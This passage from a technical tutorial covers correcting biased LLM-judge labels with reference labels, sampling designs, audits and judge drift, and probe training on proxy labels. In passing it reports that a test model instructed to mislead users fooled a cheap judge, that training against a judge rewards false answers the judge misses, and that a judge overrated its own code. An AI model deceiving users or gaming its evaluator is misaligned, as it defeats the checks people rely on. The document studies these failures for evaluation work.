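and the margin is 4.3 points. The last column of the table gives the number of reference labels that would achieve the same margin without a judge.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.9 points | None, since the bias remains |
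| Rogan-Gladen | 23% | 6.4 points | 165 |
| Reference labels alone | 23% | 5.8 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23% | 5.0 points | 274 |
| PPI++ | 23% | 4.3 points | 365 |

The methods all give 23% because the judge flags exactly 30% of both sets. In practice the two shares differ by chance. If the judge had flagged 33% of the 10,000 answers, Rogan-Gladen would give 27.1%, plain prediction-powered inference 26.0%, PPI++ 24.8%, and the reference labels alone still 23%. The team should choose the method beforehand, as with the rule for accepting a judge.

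### How the methods compare on LLM judges

With any imperfect judge that does better than chance, optimally weighted PPI++ is the most precise of the three corrections, followed by plain prediction-powered inference and then Rogan-Gladen. Where the reference labels alone fall in this ranking depends on how good the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and yes-or-no labels, plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and optimally weighted PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. A maximum-likelihood fit of the base rate, sensitivity and specificity together, using both the reference labels and the judge's labels, does as well as PPI++, so Rogan-Gladen's inefficiency doesn't come from modelling the judge's error rates.

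In the simulations, a judge with 60% to 80% sensitivity and specificity labelled about 2,000 items, of which 1%, 5% or 10% also had reference labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain prediction-powered inference. At 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' responses. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The researchers kept 10% of the human votes as a calibration set, hid the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.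 They were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, using the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near one half, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing here, which isn't surprising given that J was between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ kept the poor judges' bias out of the estimate, but it couldn't make up for the information missing from their labels.

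For ratings on a scale, a single weight may not be enough, because the step from 1 to 2 may correspond to a smaller change in the reference value than the step from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing each rating with the average reference value of the items that received it, then correcting the remaining error as before. In simulations where the relation between ratings and reference values was curved, this gave narrower confidence intervals than PPI++.

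### What the corrections assume

All these results depend on the calibration set being a random sample of the collection the team wants to describe. The judge described earlier overstated the rate by 2 points for short answers and 14 points for long ones. With equal numbers of each, its labels give a rate of 28% when the true rate is 20%. If the fact-checker labels only short answers to save time, the team will subtract 2 points and report 26%, and the margin of error won't account for the remaining 6-point error. A team can check some kinds of answer more often than others, but only if it knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

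The team also has to finalize the judge's prompt before it uses the calibration set. Otherwise the judge may make fewer errors on those 200 answers than it would on a typical 200 of the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The margins again assume that the items are independent.

None of these methods corrects errors in the reference labels. If the fact-checker's mistakes make a true rate of 20% look like 26%, every method in the table will converge to 26%.

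### Error rates borrowed from another population

Fact-checking 200 answers from every new model is expensive, so a team may want to reuse its old calibration set. It seems the team can do this with Rogan-Gladen, because the correction remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the judge flags 20% of a new model's answers. With the old error rates, Rogan-Gladen gives (0.200 − 0.130)/0.740, or 9.5%. Subtracting the old average error of 7 points would give 13%, which is wrong even if the error rates haven't changed, because a collection with more true answers produces more false alarms.

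But sensitivity and specificity often change. In the original example, suppose the team had borrowed a specificity of 95% from another model's answers, where the judge recognised true answers more reliably. With sensitivity still at 87%, the corrected rate would be 0.25/0.82 = 30.5%, slightly worse than no correction. A borrowed specificity of 80% would give 15%. The team could not detect either mistake from the 10,000 proxy labels alone.

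*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a real case in which Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3 12B's right answers to biology questions from its wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
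| Rogan-Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates more than doubled an estimate that was already in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. When the judge's J is near zero for one of the models, it makes sense to collect more human labels or weaken the claim.

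The mathematics questions show that a shared calibration set can mislead even when the interval for the difference between the judge's two J values includes zero. That interval did include zero, but Rogan-Gladen with a shared set put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. PPI++ with separate sets put Gemma 0.9 points behind, and its interval included the true difference. Sharing one calibration set in PPI++ would not avoid the problem, because the weight would have to be 1/J to stay unbiased for a new model, and this turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen.

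### How few reference labels are enough

The variance formulas rely on large samples, and PPI++ estimates its weight from the same few labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, quotes a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference performs poorly, and sometimes worse than ordinary methods, when there are very few labels. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each model or prompt being compared. His open-source Python package, evalstats, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. It also shrinks the weight to allow for the uncertainty in estimating it.

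Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests on simulated data with no real difference between the conditions, varying the judge's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of human labels. Across about 3.7 million trials, the tests' false positive rate was close to the intended 5%. The same tests often gave false positives when run on uncorrected judge scores.

High agreement did not prevent false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was worst when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one setting with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests were still false positives. A likely reason is that when a judge's labels have little random noise, even a small bias looks statistically significant. In a control without this bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5%.

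In one of his demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a few labels change the conclusion. A student adds style rules to a model's instructions, and the true benefit is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge favours long responses and the rules make responses shorter, so the difference in its scores on 60 items is −0.08 points. The student then rates 15 random items under each set of instructions. Although the judge's agreement with these ratings looks excellent at 0.83, using them to correct its estimate gives a benefit of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

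An interval based on 15 or 30 reference labels may be trustworthy, but it will be wide. With 30 labels, the base rate in the running example would have a margin of about 15 points from the labels alone and 11 points with PPI++. With only 15 labels, a judge with a 13% error rate will match the fact-checker on every answer about 12% of the time. Prediction-powered inference will then estimate the judge's error as zero and give a tiny margin. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the calibration set for each condition, with one small judge error in each direction, and disclosing this.

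Before hiring a fact-checker, a team can work out what a judge would be worth:

equivalent reference labels = *m* / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*) ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels, and *N* is the total number of items, including the calibration set. In the example, ρ² is 0.131² / (0.21 × 0.1771) = 0.46, and 200 reference labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as 365 reference labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the gain in his simulations averaged about 1.6 times. At 0.2 the gain could be as low as 1.06 times, which would hardly be worth the effort.

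Another option with few labels is to accept a little bias in return for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* fits the base rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates inside 75% intervals computed from the calibration set. In the example, this would keep sensitivity between roughly 80% and 91%. The reported mean squared errors are up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence. The gains were largest where labels were fewest. However, an interval that misses the true error rate biases the estimate.

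### Why a weak judge at best halves the work

Even with unlimited proxy labels, the gain in the formula for equivalent labels can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.86 in the example. The team's gain is already 1.83, so a million more proxy labels would only reduce its margin from 4.32 to 4.28 points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this ceiling is low when the model being evaluated may be better than the judge, which is when researchers most want a cheap judge. If the judge agrees with the reference no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. No unbiased correction can then reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half, so a team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one.

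A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the judge's verdicts are wrong on at least 10%. The judge's errors consist of missed failures and false alarms. If it catches every failure, all its errors are false alarms, so there are at least as many false alarms as real failures. If it misses some, there are fewer correct flags, and the false alarms must still at least equal them. Either way, no more than half of the judge's flags are correct. The best case is a judge that catches all the failures and raises an equal number of false alarms, for which

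ρ² = (1 − 2*e*) / (2(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the model's error rate. At 10% this is 0.44, a gain of 1.8 times, and it approaches 0.5 only as errors become very rare.

Equivalently, the condition holds when a rule that marked every answer correct would agree with the reference at least as often as the judge does. The limit is therefore relevant to any search for something rare, such as deception. The table applies the formula to the judge from the discussion of agreement, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

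| Base rate of false answers | Judge's agreement | Agreement if every answer is marked true | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 1.1 times |

At a base rate of 2%, this apparently good judge saves the fact-checker about one label in eight.

The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, randomly sampled items and unbiased estimates that treat the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but they prove this extension only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that the limit rises to 2/ε if the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the evaluated model, so a judge with half as many errors could at best quadruple the value of each label. In the running example, the judge errs on 13% of answers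 and the model on 23%, which gives a limit of about 3.5, but the actual gain is 1.83.

In their experiments, on models from 2023 and 2024, the gain was mostly less than a factor of two. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts who compared chatbot responses, the gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. They also had Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities on MMLU instead of answers. The gain then slightly exceeded two when it judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

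Leaving the labels uncorrected can be much worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, and the judge marks correct answers to those questions as errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge ranks the models in reverse order.

The limit doesn't apply when checking is easier than answering. A judge with web search may be able to look up a date that the model had to recall from memory, so its error rate can be well below the model's. We can check whether this holds for a particular task by estimating ρ² on the calibration set.

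### Corrections within subgroups

One correction for the whole collection may leave the estimate for every group wrong, as in the example of short and long answers. The team can instead correct each group separately. The table assumes 100 reference labels in each group, far more proxy labels, and the error rates given earlier.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 34% |
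| Average error | +2 points | +14 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% |
| Margin, reference labels alone | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Margin, prediction-powered inference | 4.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Margin, PPI++ | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |

The correction removes the false 12-point difference, though in any one sample the corrected rates would vary around 20%, within these margins. The judge helps much less on long answers, where plain prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than using the reference labels alone. Using a single weight for both groups would hide this difference in how much the judge helps.

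With ten subgroups and 200 labels, each group has only about 20, and separate corrections become very noisy. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, LACE, reduces the noise by using several cheap signals at once and by borrowing labels from neighbouring groups, such as adjacent levels of difficulty. At each level *z* it computes

estimate(*z*) = reference mean(*z*) − β(*z*) · [ signal mean on labelled items(*z*) − signal mean on all items(*z*) ]

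This is PPI++ with a list of signals in place of one proxy, and a list of weights β that may change from level to level. The signals are allowed to be biased because only the difference between their two averages enters the estimate. If the labelled items happen to look easier than the rest on these signals, the formula lowers the estimate. Using labels from nearby levels adds some bias if performance changes sharply between those levels.

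Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 reference labels. Claude Opus 4.6 judged three weaker models, and the signals included its scores under three prompts, comparisons with other models' answers, and the evaluated model's stated confidence. LACE's mean squared error was on average 5.5 times lower than with reference labels alone. Two existing methods for local or stratified prediction-powered inference had errors about 1.6 and 1.3 times as large as the labels alone. A version of LACE that used only the judge's score gained just 5%, so most of the improvement depended on the additional signals.

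The figure of 5.5 measures how well the method recovers a model's performance on those particular 500 questions. For performance on new questions of the same kind, the 500 are only a sample, and the paper's formula caps the gain within a group at the number of items divided by the number of labels. With 200 labels for 500 questions, the cap is 2.5. The result doesn't conflict with the factor-of-two limit, because the judge was much stronger than the models it evaluated.

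### The labels after the correction

The corrected rate of 23% implies that many of the judge's 10,000 labels are wrong. About a third of the 3,000 flagged answers, or 1,000, are probably true, and about 4% of the 7,000 unflagged answers, or 300, are probably false. That leaves 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 false answers, or 23% of the 10,000. But the correction does not show which 1,300 labels are wrong. Every flagged answer is still labeled "false", so a probe trained on these labels will still learn from about 1,000 mislabeled true answers.

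The team could replace each label with the probability that the answer is false, 67% for flagged answers and 4% for the others. The probabilities would have the right average, but all 3,000 flagged answers would get the same one, so the team couldn't use them to separate the 2,000 false answers from the rest. Finding individual errors requires new information about specific answers, such as a second judge's verdict or another check by the fact-checker.

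## Choosing which items get the expensive label, and when to check again

A fact-checker can recheck only a small share of the judge's labels, so the team has to choose which ones. Random sampling works badly when the property is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 answers, or 1%, contain an invented legal citation. A random sample of 200 will contain two of them on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. The 95% margin on the estimated rate is about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. To find 40 positives on average, the fact-checker would have to read 4,000 answers.

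### Sampling designs

The judge's own labels can guide the choice. Suppose the judge flags 3,000 answers, of which 800 really contain an invented citation. The other 200 are among the 97,000 answers that it passes. In stratified sampling, the team splits the collection into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size:

rate = 0.03 × share of positives in the flagged sample + 0.97 × share of positives in the unflagged sample

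| Design for 200 checks | Flagged answers checked | Unflagged answers checked | Positives found, on average | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 6 | about 194 | 2 | 0.70 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 27 | 0.46 points |
| Most precise split | 46 | 154 | 13 | 0.40 points |

Splitting the checks equally between groups finds the most positives, which suits a team that wants examples to study. The split that estimates the total most precisely gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Most checks then go to the unflagged answers, because that group is so large that even a few missed positives per thousand change the total.

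In uncertainty-based sampling, the team checks the answers on which the judge is least confident, or on which two versions of its prompt disagree. This is a good way to find mistakes while improving the prompt. But if the team checks only the most uncertain answers, the sample contains no evidence about the judge's confident mistakes.

Importance sampling gives every item a chance of being selected, with a higher chance for items that will probably affect the estimate more. The team doesn't know these effects before labelling, so it uses the proxy to predict them.

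### Weights for unequal chances

When some items are more likely to be selected than others, a plain average of the labels is biased. The team can correct this by dividing each label by the item's chance of selection. For *N* items with labels *y* (1 for a positive, 0 otherwise) and selection probabilities π,

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *y*/π over the sampled items

An item with a one-in-ten chance of being selected counts ten times when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that every item has some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance.

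An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate for a particular sample. In the equal split, a flagged answer has a 1 in 30 chance of selection and an unflagged answer has a 1 in 970 chance. Suppose the fact-checker finds 27 positives among the flagged answers and none among the unflagged ones. The estimate is 27 × 30 = 810 positives, or 0.81%. If one unflagged answer is also positive, it adds 970, more than the other 27 combined, and the estimate rises to 1.78%. About four in five samples will contain no unflagged positives, and their estimates will usually be too low.

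The problem gets worse as the probabilities shrink. If the team gave a confidently passed answer a 1 in 5,000 chance of being checked and it turned out to be positive, that answer alone would add 5 percentage points to the estimated rate. A minimum probability limits how much one label can change the estimate, but it uses up labels. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, no label counts for more than 1,000 answers, but covering 100,000 answers at that rate takes about 100 of the 200 checks. The same weights work in prediction-powered inference, where the team applies them to the proxy's errors.

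### Choosing images for human raters

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling to check text descriptions of neurons in image-recognition networks. Earlier studies usually showed raters the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fit them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the described concept. If a neuron responds only to lizards, the description "animal" fits all its top images, even though most animal images don't activate it. Raters therefore need to see other images too.

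The researchers measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Three ratings of every image would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample isn't a good substitute, because a single ImageNet category covers only 50 of the images, and a random sample of 90 would miss it entirely about 91% of the time.

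To choose better images, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. An image's chance of selection was roughly proportional to

| standardised activation × standardised SigLIP score |

where standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Images that strongly activated the neuron and seemed to contain the concept were the most likely to be chosen. A small constant gave every image some chance, and inverse-probability weights corrected for the uneven selection. SigLIP's mistakes at this stage could make the estimate noisier, but they didn't replace the raters' answers. This reached about the same accuracy as random sampling with around 30 times fewer images. Choosing images by activation alone also did much better than random sampling, though not as well as using SigLIP.

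The raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, one such rater would produce about 6,500 false positives and only 44 true ones. The researchers combined ratings with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present:

odds = prior odds × (0.87/0.13)^(yes ratings − no ratings)

Two yes ratings raise a prior probability of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a prior of 50% to 98%. Using SigLIP's score as the prior cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by another factor of about five compared with the other ways of combining ratings, including a majority vote.

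The final study used 90 images per description and two raters per image, at $0.004 a rating, or $0.72 per description. It covered 100 neurons in each of two networks and five methods of writing descriptions, for a total of $720. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000, which is $720 multiplied by the combined saving factor of 150 (30 × 5).

They checked the accuracy in a simulation and in a test with real people. For the simulation, they described neurons with ImageNet's own categories, so they already had a label for every image and could compute the true correlation. They estimated it from small samples, with and without artificial label errors. In the test with real people, nine raters labelled each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". From subsets of these ratings, the researchers estimated that 90 images and two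 raters would give a correlation within about 12% of the true value on average with the SigLIP prior, and about 16% with a fixed prior of 1%. Five neurons with such clear concepts are a favourable test, and errors may be larger for descriptions that SigLIP and untrained raters match to images less reliably.

The SigLIP prior also makes the reference label depend partly on the proxy. When the two raters disagree, their votes cancel and the formula returns SigLIP's score. Linear Explanations, the method that came first, had used SigLIP to produce its descriptions. It also came first with the fixed prior, so SigLIP's influence on the labels doesn't explain the whole result. But its lead over the runner-up was then only about 1.2 standard errors in each network, if we treat the methods' averages as independent. When the methods being compared use the same model as the labelling procedure, a team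 should report the results based on human ratings alone.

### Sending uncertain labels to an expert

To train a probe, the team needs better individual labels. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) keep the proxy labels that the labelling model is confident about and send the other items to an expert. They set the confidence cut-off so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset stays below a chosen limit.

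Suppose the team wants a 95% probability that at most 5% of its 10,000 labels are wrong. The judge is wrong on 13% of answers overall and reports one of four levels of confidence. The team doesn't know the error rates in this table in advance.

| Judge's confidence | Answers | Error rate | Wrong labels | Wrong labels if the team keeps this level and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 0.8% of the whole set |
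| High | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | 3.2% |
| Low | 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 8.2% |
| Very low | 1,000 | 48% | 480 | 13.0% |

1. The expert labels a random sample of answers from the whole set.
2. For each possible cut-off, the team estimates the last column from the sample and computes an upper confidence limit. If some answers were more likely to be sampled than others, it uses inverse-probability weights.
3. It keeps the proxy labels up to the last cut-off before the upper limit exceeds 5%.
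4. The expert labels everything else.

With a sample of 500 that matched these error rates, the upper limit for keeping the top two levels would be about 4.5%, so the team could keep those 7,000 proxy labels. With a sample of 200, the limit would be about 5.2%, and the expert would have to label the second level too. With the sample of 500, the expert would label the 3,000 uncertain answers and about 350 sampled answers from the confident levels, a third of the dataset.

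The team can compare many cut-offs without the usual adjustment for multiple tests. Moving the cut-off to include more proxy labels can only add errors, so the true error first exceeds the allowed level at a single cut-off. The procedure can choose a cut-off with too much error only if the confidence limit is wrong at that point.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had expert labels, with a limit of 5% and a 95% guarantee. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its confidence, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled the photographs. The last column shows the results of instead keeping every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%.

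| Task | Error with proxy labels only | Expert labels saved by the method | Fixed cut-off: labels saved / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 17.8% / 3.0% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% / 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% / 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% / 3.2% |

The fixed cut-off did slightly better on two tasks and broke the 5% limit on the other two. Without expert labels, a team couldn't have known which would happen on a given task.

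On the news articles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4% of the expert labels and GPT-4o alone saved 13.8%. A router that chose between the two models' labels for each article saved 41.6%, after training on a small set of expert-labelled articles. The researchers trained a new measure of uncertainty at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second model and how much from better confidence scores. A simpler adjustment of GPT-4o's confidence, based on the political leaning of each article's source, raised its saving only from 13.7% to 16.7%.

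The guarantee covers the average error over one dataset. It assumes the expert is correct, and it doesn't apply to subgroups or to answers added later. The remaining mistakes are also all on items where the proxy was confident. If those mistakes have something in common, such as a widely repeated false claim, a probe can still learn it from a dataset with 95% correct labels.

### Why a check expires

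*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when an unchanged judge agrees less with human evaluators as the incoming cases change. Replacing the model being labelled can also reduce agreement. Revising the judge's prompt in response can fix known failures but introduce errors in cases it used to judge correctly.

*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the judge may also change without the team doing anything, because a provider can update a model or its hidden instructions without notice. The paper proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels that the judge labels again over time. Since the items and human labels stay the same, any shift in the judge's labels beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from a change in the judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a similar set whenever the provider, model version,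 numerical precision or decoding settings change.

Rerunning the judge on an anchor set needs no new human labels, but it can't detect a change in the answers being judged. The team needs human labels on a fresh sample of answers to detect that. If the judge's agreement with human labels falls on the new answers but stays the same on the anchor set, the change is probably in the answers rather than the judge.

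Optimising a system against the proxy can quickly make an earlier check of the proxy useless. Suppose a team runs the judge with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 100,000 answers, of which 20,000 are false, and discards every answer it flags. That leaves 80,000 answers, of which 8,000 are false. If the judge gives the same verdicts when run again, it will flag none of them, although 10% are false. Its sensitivity on this collection has fallen from 60% to zero, even though the judge itself has not changed. Training a model to satisfy the judge can have a similar effect, because training rewards false answers that the judge fails to flag.

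*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes repeated checks on LLM judges in a working system, where they screen short texts that explain recommendations. Each week, people label about 300 texts, spread across those the judge accepted, accepted after revision, and rejected. The sample includes extra texts about new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team compares the judge and each human rater with the raters' majority label, and retunes the judge if it falls outside the range of human performance. The judge stayed within that range throughout a large online test, but reading the disagreements each week repeatedly uncovered patterns of failure that the agreement scores would have missed.

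### An audit for each new model

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn the repeated check into a statistical test. They first use reference labels on one model's responses to learn a function *f* that converts the judge's score, and optionally the response's length, into the expected reference score. Before applying *f* to another model, they collect a small set of reference labels for that model and test whether

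average of (reference score − *f*) = 0

If the average differs significantly from zero, the team should either refit the function with labels from the new model or not report an absolute score for that model. The recommended audit size is 50 to 200 labels per model. The same test can compare time periods or groups of users.

Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five set-ups: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of the 70B model told to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the reference. The results therefore show how well a cheap model can predict an expensive one, but not how well it agrees with people.

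With reference labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of set-ups correctly 99% of the time, compared with an average of 94% across all the sample sizes and label shares tested. The cost fell from $55 to $4.05, excluding audits. At the same prices, 50 audit labels for each of the other four set-ups would add about $0.44, and 200 each would add about $1.76.

Three of the four audited set-ups passed. The misleading one failed because the converted judge scores rated its responses an average of 0.31 higher than GPT-5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked last. The conversion function was learned from ordinary answers and failed on answers written to mislead, so the same problem could affect anyone labelling deception. This failure was easy to detect because the difference was so large.

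A second experiment used programming problems, with automatic tests as the reference and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two of the four audited set-ups failed. One wrote deliberately faulty code, and 31% of its programs scored in a range where the function was fitted on few examples. The other was GPT-4o-mini itself, and the converted scores overrated its code by 6.5 points. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the judge favouring its own work, and they advise against using a model to judge itself without an audit.

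Even a change in the base rate can invalidate the function. In a separate test on human preferences, one of the two possible outcomes made up about half the cases. The estimate was 14 points too low when that outcome made up 30% of the calibration set and 14 points too high when it made up 70%.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. If *f* gives the 67% and 4% probabilities from the earlier correction example, an audit of 50 answers has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 12 points, and an audit of 200 has the same chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points. Smaller shifts will often pass, so the team should report the interval for the average difference as well as whether the audit passed. The audit can also miss errors that cancel out between two subgroups, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge.

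### How to spend 500 reference labels

Suppose the team can afford 500 fact-checks, and the judge is the one from the correction example, with a 13% error rate on 10,000 answers of which 23% are false. One reasonable split is:

| Purpose | Labels | How to choose the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt development | 100 | Mostly answers on which the judge is unsure or two prompts disagree |
| Agreement test | 150 | At random |
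| Correction | 150 | At random, added to the 150 from the agreement test |
| Later audit | 100 | At random from new answers, when something changes |

The development labels don't count towards the agreement test or the correction. The agreement test would contain about 35 false answers. If the judge caught 30 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 71% to 94%. If the judge fails, the 150 answers in the test can be used for development, and the next 150 for a new test.

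If the judge passes and the team doesn't change the prompt, it can use both random samples for the correction. With 300 labels, the PPI++ margin is about 3.5 points, compared with 5.0 for 150. The first sample may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the team would have stopped if the judge had done badly on it, so it is worth checking that the second gives similar error rates. The same 300 answers can then serve as the anchor set.

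The team should save the last 100 labels until there is something new to audit, because the judge's performance on today's answers can't show how it will perform on next month's. An audit of 100 could detect a shift of about 10 points with 80% probability. If the team expects to replace the model every month, it should move labels from development to audits.

Landesberg and Narayan also give a rule for dividing money between the two kinds of label:

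reference labels / proxy labels = √(proxy price / reference price) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

In plain prediction-powered inference, the calibration variance is the variance of the judge's errors (0.125 here), and the evaluation variance is the variance of its labels (0.21). If a fact-check costs $2 and a judge label costs one cent, the best ratio is about one fact-check for every 18 judge labels, or about 5,500 judge labels for 300 fact-checks. Once the team has that many, extra money would reduce the margin of error more if they spent part of it on fact-checks instead of all of it on judge labels.

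A different goal would change the split. For a property with a 1% base rate, the team should stratify the two random samples by the judge's verdict, since 300 random answers would contain only about three positives. If the team needs at least 95% of the individual labels to be correct, the method of Candès and colleagues would require about 3,350 fact-checks with this judge, far more than 500. The team could instead label a smaller collection, look for a judge with more informative confidence scores, or accept a higher error rate.

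## Training and testing probes on proxy labels

A probe trained and tested on the same judge's labels gets credit for repeating the judge's mistakes. This can happen with the hallucination detectors of Obeso and colleagues, because the same procedure labeled both the training data and the long test answers. The paper also includes an audit of those labels.

### From web searches to a probe

1. The team collected prompts that ask for detailed facts about specialist topics, famous people, research papers and court cases. Five models answered them, and with some short trivia answers this gave about 25,000 training samples.
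2. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities (names, dates, numbers and citations) with the help of web search, marking the shortest piece of text that contained each one. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so the team discarded any piece that didn't match the answer word for word.
3. Every token inside an unsupported entity became a positive example. Tokens in supported entities, and tokens outside all entities, became negative ones.
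4. The probe read the activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers and gave each token a probability. Training first scored every token, then gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each entity. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be wrong.
5. To test the probe, the team took its highest token score in each entity and compared these scores with Claude's labels on answers to new prompts.

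The team also trained probes with adapters, small sets of extra weights that let training adjust the model as well as the probe. The table gives the results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | AUROC | Hallucinated entities caught at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 30% |
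| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |

In the label audit, the human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of the 50 entities. In the test with seeded errors, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities (84.2% specificity). Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than a model's natural mistakes, so the real error rates may be higher.

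The training method makes missed errors less harmful. If Claude overlooks an invented date, the date's tokens count as negative examples, but tokens outside the annotated entities have only a tenth of the weight of those inside. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for flagging the date. A supported entity that Claude wrongly flags has the full weight.

### Three kinds of label noise

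The effect of wrong labels on a probe depends on which items have them. With uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With class-dependent noise, the judge misses positives at one rate and wrongly flags negatives at another, but all items of the same true class are equally likely to be mislabeled. With item-dependent noise, that likelihood also varies with properties such as length or topic.

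The earlier formula for the share of flagged answers also applies to a group of answers that look the same to the probe:

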